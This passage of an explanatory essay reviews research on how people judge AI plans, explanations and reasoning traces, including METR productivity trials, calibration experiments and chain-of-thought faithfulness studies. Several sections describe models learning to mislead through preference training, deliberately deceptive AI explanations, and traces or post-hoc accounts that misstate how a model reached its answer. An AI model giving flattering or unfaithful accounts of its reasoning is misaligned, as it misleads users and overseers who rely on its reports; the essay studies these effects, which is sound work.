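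This limits what the study can show about planning ability. People who preferred an unhelpful plan hadn't necessarily overrated the model, since it wrote both plans. The model also didn't have to carry out its own plan. The tasks were tiny compared with planning a week in Japan. A wrong choice might matter more on a longer job, where the plans could differ more. But a longer plan may also contain more visible clues to its quality, such as two hotels booked for the same night, so people wouldn't necessarily choose any worse.

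### Training models on what people prefer

Preferences matter beyond the individual user because developers train models on them. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers. The developer then trains a reward model to predict their choices, typically by giving each answer a score such that

P(people choose A over B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

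Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The formula has the same structure as the one for success with a plan, but it uses votes instead of results as data. An answer's score rises when it attracts votes, whether or not it would help anyone.

If a developer trained a model on the votes from this experiment, the model could win more votes on trivia questions by cutting a step or repeating words from the question. Cutting a step might also help the user, but there is no good evidence that repeating words would. If training rewards both changes equally, the model will learn to write plans that look more helpful than they are. Balepur and colleagues warn that models trained this way may trick users, and cite Wen and colleagues' paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

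The reward models' results in the experiment give some support to this worry. In trivia, the models picked the plan users preferred 63% of the time on average, but the plan that helped users only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. In maths the figures were 58% and 56%, a negligible difference. The models picked the plan that helped the agent only 35% to 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In trivia, their tendency to favour plans with extra steps probably explains part of this.

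Balepur and colleagues didn't train a language model on people's preferences, so they didn't observe a model getting worse from such training. They also checked the plans by hand, which probably removed many of the bad ones. To catch careless participants, they included comparisons in which one plan was clearly incorrect. They excluded only seven people for failing these or similar checks, so people can evidently reject a terrible plan. Preference training could therefore teach a model to avoid terrible plans first and, once most of its plans are decent, mainly teach it to present them better. Clear explanations would then be weaker evidence of ability, because more of the models that plan badly would give them.

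Developers could instead reward a model when its plan leads to a correct answer. Balepur and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a correct plan may still be hard for people to follow. They recommend collecting results from people who use the plans. Their study cost $4,000 for 300 short questions, and the method would cost far more for plans that take a week to carry out. The problem is easier when an agent carries out its own plan, because the developer can run the plan and check the outcome. For a travel plan, judging the outcome would still depend on the traveller's preferences.

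### Judging help after the work is done

Balepur and colleagues' participants chose between plans before trying them. People may judge a tool more accurately after working with it for a while. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tested this with programmers. The programmers judged how much AI tools sped up their work, which is a broader question than whether a model can plan.

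For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for that task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

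The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues found a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so the developers could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about how AI affected the time they took, possibly because they never did the same task both ways. A developer who finishes a task in 71 minutes with AI doesn't find out that it would have taken 60 without it, just as nobody in the planning experiment found out how they would have done with the other plan. Experience alone can't correct this kind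 of mistake if people never get to make the comparison.

The slowdown itself is now out of date. From August 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, ran a larger experiment with newer tools. Ten developers from the first study took part, along with 47 new ones. METR reports the change in time with AI as follows:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
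|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero, but both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

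The later experiment also gives weak evidence that developers know where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the difference is real, developers could partly tell which tasks AI would speed up more, even if their forecasts were off on average.

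People's own estimates remain much higher than these measurements. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time per task. The median answers to questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both can be true, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week but gain little if the display wasn't important.

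Some answers seem too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier study, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned to correct for overconfidence, or they may have overcorrected.

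The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an even higher figure: Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed these informal polls and treated them as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

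Today's users may not be wrong by as much as the 16 developers were. The developers' study is the only one METR knows of that measured both beliefs and actual times for the same people and the same work, and its tools are more than a year old. Newer models can make a large difference. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people worked on speeding up a program with one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a claim of working three times as fast is realistic.

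A programmer could check whether AI speeds up their own work by running a small version of METR's trial. They would forecast how long each task will take, toss a coin to decide whether to use AI, and record the actual time. A few dozen tasks would be too few to detect a 10% difference but should be enough to test a belief that AI makes the work three times as fast.

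## Experiments on how explanations change confidence in a model's answers

People deciding whether to believe a model's answer often have only the text to judge by. Researchers have varied that text and measured how people's confidence changed. They used exam problems, trivia and news headlines because answers to these are easy to score as right or wrong.

These experiments tested answers to questions, which limits what they show about planning. An answer is right or wrong as a whole, whereas a plan has steps that a reader can compare with each other and that somebody still has to carry out. Participants also judged single answers, not how reliably the model answers questions of that kind. An effect measured on trivia may therefore be larger or smaller for a travel plan. But plan descriptions also contain reasons, links and hedges, and vary in length, so it is useful to know whether each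 of these only changes readers' confidence or also helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### How much readers learn from an ordinary explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in an answer with the model's internal confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to add up to 1. If C had the highest rescaled probability, at 0.46, the model's answer was C and its internal confidence was 46%. For trivia questions, GPT-4o mini first wrote a short answer. The researchers then asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the rescaled probability of "true" as its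 internal confidence.

Participants never saw these numbers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions, along with the model's answer to each and the explanation it wrote when asked to justify that answer. They then estimated the probability that each answer was right.

| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
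|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers grouped the estimates by confidence, found how far average confidence was from accuracy in each group, and averaged these distances. An error of 0.264 means that readers were off by about 26 points on average. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they were overconfident. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" in a different sense, for the difference between the readers' error and the model's.)

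Some of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They covered all levels of internal confidence about evenly, which left out many easy questions. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who correctly expected 85% accuracy on ordinary trivia would have looked overconfident by 22 percentage points.

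The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, though. Readers who expect too many right answers can still rate the right ones higher, but these readers did so only slightly more often than chance. The model's probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities. Knowing the subject didn't clearly help either. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence that this difference was real.

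They suggest two reasons why explanations sound more certain than the model's internal confidence warrants. One is training on people's preferences, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that a model that has already given an answer tends to continue with text that fits it. The experiments didn't test either idea.

### Length and hedging

In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that varied in stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and in whether the explanation was long, short or absent. For GPT-3.5, the long, short and no-explanation versions had median lengths of 115, 34 and 9 words.

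People were more confident in the same answers when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did. Both AUROCs are low partly because the researchers used each expression of confidence, such as "I am sure", about equally often for each question, so the wording gave no information about whether the answer was right.

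Hedging strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. They trusted "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" ones less, and "not sure" ones least. Hedging would therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the model hedged mostly when it was wrong. To estimate how much it would help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when internal confidence was up to 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was 65% to 75%, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

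| Model | Readers' calibration error, ordinary wording | Matched wording | Readers' AUROC, ordinary wording | Matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence reduced the difference in AUROC between readers and model by between a third and two thirds. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations. No participant used a model that consistently hedged when its internal confidence was low, so it is unclear how people would respond to one over time.

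Telling a model to hedge can also make its explanation worse. On one question, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A booking assistant told to sound less certain might similarly invent a problem with a suitable train.

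Better-matched confidence didn't lead to better answers, because people who realised that the model's answer was doubtful usually didn't know the right one. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A traveller is in a better position than these participants when an assistant is unsure about a train, because they can look up the timetable before paying.

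### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by watching 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, participants agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they still agreed in 9 of 13 cases and were about as confident (6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when it was right).

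Participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. In the same way, a traveller who asks an assistant several times whether an itinerary works may become more confident that it does.

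Noticing contradictions and checking sources seemed to help more. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, kept asking about it, and reached the right answer. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of these cases.

Kim and colleagues then tested explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model named Theta suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. Some suggestions came with an explanation ChatGPT had written for that answer, and some came with three links. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

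The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. For a yes-or-no decision like this, the AUROC is (1 + share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / 2.

| What Theta gave with its answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.445 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.477 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.526 |
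| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.515 |

Without help, participants did worse than guessing because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. Kim and colleagues don't report the difference between these increases as significant, so there is no good evidence that explanations helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also gave the justification almost the same rating whether Theta was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51).

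Without an explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and this difference was significant. 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Opening a link probably caused some of this difference, but people who open links may also be more careful.

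The links were real, and the pages mostly contained accurate and relevant information. Fake or irrelevant links might make people more confident without helping them, since some participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. In an itinerary, a link to a hotel's home page looks reassuring even if nobody has checked that the hotel has a room.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of right answers, the table implies the following accuracy for participants:

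- With sources only: 73.4% × p + 31.8% × (1 − p)
- With both: 79.9% × p + 23.1% × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p is about 57%. Above that, people would make fewer mistakes with both, if they behaved as they did in the experiment. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree can therefore still improve their results if the model is usually right. But if one wrong booking costs more than several good ones save, sources alone may be better.

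Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

A contradiction can help readers because it shows that at least one statement is false, and they can spot it without knowing the subject. In this case, simple division is enough to find it. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so finding one was good evidence that the answer was wrong. Consistency was much weaker evidence that the answer was right, because only 12 of the 21 consistent explanations supported right answers. It should have raised a reader's confidence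 only from 50% to 57%.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers didn't add the contradictions, so the three questions that contained them may have differed from the others in some other way. And about 70% of people still accepted the answer, either because they missed the contradiction or didn't think it mattered. Someone reading a travel plan can deliberately look for contradictions, for example by checking whether each day starts in the city where the previous day ended.

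### Readers who can't check the answer

People who can solve a problem don't need an explanation to judge the answer. So in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) aimed to study people who can follow an explanation but can't solve the problem. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

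Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC | False trust |
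|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.531 | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.580 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.605 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.575 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.604 | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, and accepted many more right ones. Their AUROC was as high as that of people who saw arguments for and against the answer. People who saw no explanation had the highest false trust. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, and that only the arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

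The differences are also uncertain because each percentage of accepted answers comes from about 100 judgements. The difference between accepting 54.2% and 46.9% of wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The increase from 60.4% to 75.0% for right answers with the trace is stronger evidence, but it is one of many possible comparisons.

Showing users arguments for and against an answer is still promising. People who saw both arguments accepted the same share of answers as people who saw only the answer (57.3%), but more of the answers they accepted were right. The argument against may be more convincing when there is a real mistake to point out. In the one published example, the answer was right, and the argument against listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none that the solution contained. A traveller who asks an assistant for the strongest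 reason its itinerary could fail may worry more about "the last train leaves at 9 p.m." than about "delays are possible".

The explanations that participants found most helpful weren't the ones that helped them most. They said the post-hoc argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with only 56.5% for the trace. Yet a different model had written the post-hoc argument after seeing the answer. (Whether a trace is itself faithful is a separate question.)

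When judging answers, participants also gave far too much weight to how helpful they found the trace. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and 44% in the second, so finding a trace helpful was only weak evidence that the answer was right.

### Explanations written to mislead

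A model can also write a convincing explanation for an answer it was told to defend. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI verdict, with or without a reason, and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. GPT-3, an old model, wrote the reasons, and the researchers selected the best ones.

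An AI's wrong verdicts on whether headlines were true changed people's beliefs more when the AI gave a reason. Reasons for wrong verdicts were also more persuasive than reasons for right ones. This may partly reflect how much room people had to change their minds. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 on a 1-to-5 scale can move up by only one point if the AI agrees, but down by three if it disagrees. The writing probably doesn't explain the difference, since the two sets of reasons didn't differ significantly in length, reading level or tone.

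At least one of the published examples is also questionable. Danry and colleagues label the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. If they used the same labels in the experiment, they counted people as deceived for believing something true.

The researchers also looked at whether the reasoning was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow if the stated reasons were true. (This is a different sense of "valid" from a valid plan.) One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, a US healthcare provider, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said that the organization was launching a national bus tour. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that the event existed.

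Explanations with invalid reasoning were less persuasive. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which summarises a version of the study with nearly 600 people, cites this as a reason to teach logical thinking. Teaching it may be worthwhile, but the result doesn't show that people noticed the faulty logic. In the 2024 version, the researchers and GPT-4, not the participants, assessed the logic. An explanation that has little to do with a headline may be less persuasive even to readers who couldn't say what is wrong with it. Better performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test didn't reliably protect people from the deceptive explanations.

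An explanation can also be logical but rest on a false fact. "The hotel is next to the station, so you can catch the 6 a.m. train" is reasonable, but the conclusion may be wrong if the hotel is across town. Readers can find a gap in the reasoning from the text alone, but to catch this error they have to look up the hotel's location.

None of these experiments varied only the fluency of an explanation, so they don't show how much fluency matters by itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that people rely on fluency when they lack the time or knowledge to judge the content. This is plausible and seems consistent with the effect of length.

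### From one success to other tasks

Believing one of a model's answers is different from believing that the model will do well on the next task. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for how people get from the first belief to the second. In the paper's survey, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

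For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so they didn't assume that a model that is good at one thing is good at everything. Vafa and colleagues give the example that people may expect a model that can answer college physics questions to manage elementary maths, but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature. When people did change their estimates, the changes were predictable enough that a small language model could learn to identify which pairs of questions would cause them.

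A more capable model can be worse to use if seeing what it does well leads users to overestimate it. In one example, two models can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics.

Suppose this user has 50 arithmetic questions, 30 on single-variable calculus and 20 on multivariable calculus. They give the first model only the arithmetic, and it gets all 50 right. They give the second model everything, and it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses c points, the first model scores 50 and the second scores 70 − 30c. The second is the worse choice when c is more than two thirds, even though it can answer every question the first can.

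Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models did worse, because people became overconfident in them after seeing little of what they could do. The researchers inferred this from a program that predicts people's beliefs and did not watch people choose tasks for the models. The models are also old, and newer ones may have fewer surprising weaknesses.

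The same reasoning applies when an assistant explains a difficult plan well. Someone who can organise a week in Japan can almost certainly organise a day trip, because the week includes several of them. A user who expects the same of a model makes two assumptions: that a model which explains the week clearly can plan it, and that a model which can plan the week can plan the day. The chance that it can plan the day trip is

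P(day) = P(week) × P(day | week) + P(not week) × P(day | not week)

In the earlier example with a hundred agents, 60% could plan the week-long trip, and a clear explanation made the user 87% confident in an agent when only 61% was warranted. Suppose the user also believes that 99% of agents that can plan the week can plan a day trip, and 70% of the others can. After reading a clear explanation of the week's plan, the user will be 95% sure that the agent can plan the day trip. If the true figures for models are 61% for the week, and 85% and 75% for the day trip, the chance is only about 81%. It was about 81% before the explanation too, so the explanation is almost no evidence about the day trip.

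These numbers are invented, but models do sometimes fail at tasks that look easier than ones they can do. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, Claude often got about 100 moves into the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Users can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who sees a model say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 may decide that it can't be trusted with anything harder, and reject a good itinerary without reading it.

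## Studies of how people read a model's reported reasoning

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The question assumes that the trace shows how the model reached it. If it doesn't, a reader can follow every line and still be wrong about what the model did.

A traveller judging a single itinerary may not need to know whether the assistant's explanation describes how it made the plan, because they can check the steps themselves. This matters more when they are judging the assistant's planning ability. A traveller who reads that the assistant compared two routes and checked every closing time may conclude that it plans carefully and rely on its next itinerary too, but that conclusion is justified only if the assistant actually did the comparing and checking.

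Many researchers treat traces as explanations too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought, which include reasoning traces, also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. In one example, a model had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. With "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take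 throws, not midfielders like Silva.

Either explanation could convince someone who doesn't follow football. But only the order of the options had changed, and neither explanation mentions it, so at least one is plausible without being faithful.

Turpin and colleagues studied this kind of influence in 2023, before today's reasoning models existed. Agarwal and colleagues report that Turpin's team gave models worked examples before the real question, with the multiple-choice options reordered so that the right answer always came first. The models then shifted towards wrong answers and changed their explanations to match.

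Later studies mostly use hints. A researcher adds a hint to the question, and if the hint changes the model's answer, the trace counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this test is too strict, because a trace that leaves out the hint may still be accurate in what it does mention, and it is unrealistic to expect a step-by-step story to include a model's whole computation. According to the paper, reports that the best models often write unfaithful traces rely heavily on this test, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, similarly argues that the study by Turpin and colleagues disproves only the simple idea that a question affects the answer entirely through the trace.

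The objection seems right about what the hint studies prove, but an omission can still mislead a user. Suppose an assistant picks a hotel mainly because it came first in the search results, but its trace mentions only the price and the location. The trace may be accurate about both, and both may have influenced the choice. A traveller who read it would still overestimate how well the assistant compares hotels.

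### Why a trace can help without explaining the answer

Models get more answers right when they write reasoning traces. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain how a trace can help without being an account of the model's reasoning. They compare the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down interim results but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and might use abbreviations that nobody else understands, so an observer could easily misread the board.

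A language model works under a similar restriction. It computes one token, adds it to the text, and starts again from the longer text. If Sₖ is the text after k tokens and M is the computation that produces the next one, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ followed by M(Sₖ)

A model can do only a limited amount of work in each round, and only the text carries results from one round to the next. Writing therefore lets the model spread a long calculation over many rounds. But the text only has to contain what the next round needs, which may be much less than a description of the work done so far.

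Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so that

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that works out each number from the previous ones needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to reach 42. Few people would accept that list as an explanation of 42, because it doesn't state the rule. A second program might calculate two numbers in each round and write down only one. A third might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads one back. Its list of 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 would work just as well for the program but mislead anyone else.

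These programs are thought experiments. They show that a text can be useful without being an explanation, but they don't measure how often real traces fail to be explanations.

### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

In an experiment, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 simple arithmetic problems, and split the traces into sentences. To find out what a given sentence depended on, they did the following:

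1. Remove one earlier sentence and keep all the others.
2. Have the model write the later sentence again.
3. Have another model rate, from 0 to 10, how close the new sentence is in meaning to the original.
4. Call the later sentence dependent on the removed one if the rating is 2 or lower, and independent if it is 8 or higher.

The models always chose the most probable token, so only the removal could change the sentence. The researchers checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

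Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a trace up to a later sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose removal changed the later sentence. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin. The best scorers earned a bonus.

On average, participants got 29.0% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, a difference of about two questions out of 50. The best participant scored 48%. Participants who had a technical background, had more experience of AI, or took longer did no better.

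Agreement among participants didn't reliably indicate a correct answer either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and this choice was right 40% of the time, according to the results section. The abstract gives 42%, but 42% of 25 is 10.5 questions, so 40% must be correct. Random choices would do at least this well about 7% of the time, so the majority wasn't clearly better than chance.

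Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A score below chance suggests that they had fairly consistent ideas about what matters in a text, and that these ideas led them to choose sentences other than the ones that affected Qwen3.

### What the test counts as a cause

Some of these errors may be due more to the test than to the readers. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. When asked which earlier sentence led to "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20," most participants chose the one stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep. This was wrong by the study's definition because the trace repeats that fact just before the calculation, so the model can still use the second copy when the first is removed. If the test removed each copy separately,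 neither might count as a cause, even though the model couldn't do the calculation without the fact.

Under this test, the cause can also be a sentence with almost no content. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model works out the total and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this depended on the discount calculation, but the correct answer was the opening words of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have stated the total instead of questioning it. In two of the four published examples where the majority was wrong, the correct answer is a filler sentence like this one.

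Such effects are real, but they may be fragile. If a model is almost equally likely to write "Wait, is that right?" and "Therefore, the total cost should be", any small change to the earlier text can change which is more likely. The study records only the most probable sentence, so it can't distinguish a tiny shift in probability from a large one. Generating many continuations with and without each sentence would show how much their proportions change.

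Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning can change a later sentence without changing the answer. In a problem about a dance class, the model writes "Let me calculate 25% of 16" and later "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Without the earlier sentence, it starts to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead. This counts as a dependence in the test, and most participants identified it correctly, but both calculations give 4. Levy and colleagues didn't measure which sentences the final answers depended on.

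The problems were also easy enough that both models solved them all. The models may not have needed most of what they wrote. If so, the test would mainly detect influences on wording. On a harder problem, removing an interim result could do more damage, and readers might more easily see which sentences matter.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use language by very different rules from people, but their experiment can't establish this without a human comparison. People thinking aloud may also repeat facts and say "okay, let's see", and nobody knows whether readers would do better with a transcript of that.

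The experiment shows that reading a trace is a poor way to find out what influenced a particular sentence in it. A traveller who reads a trace to learn why the assistant put Kyoto before Osaka may pick the wrong reason, even if it sounds sensible. But the participants didn't have to judge whether an answer was right or whether the model could solve other problems. All the answers in the study were right, so someone who scored 25% but concluded that these models are good at simple arithmetic would have judged their ability correctly.

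### Comparing the explanation with the computation

Researchers can look inside a model while it works instead of removing sentences. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features activate others. They tested their findings by suppressing or boosting particular features and observing how the output changed.

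In one case, the researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 and told it to answer in one word. Inside the model, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced the answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

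This post-hoc explanation is unfaithful, even though the answer is right and the method it describes would work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this happens because the model can learn to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do sums internally without any such guide. If that is correct, a good explanation of a procedure may show mainly that the model was trained on good explanations of it. This would also explain why the models described earlier defined concepts correctly and then misused them.

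Lindsey and colleagues also compared traces with the computation behind them. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was working from the square root of 64, and its features showed that it was. This clear example shows that steps in a trace can be faithful.

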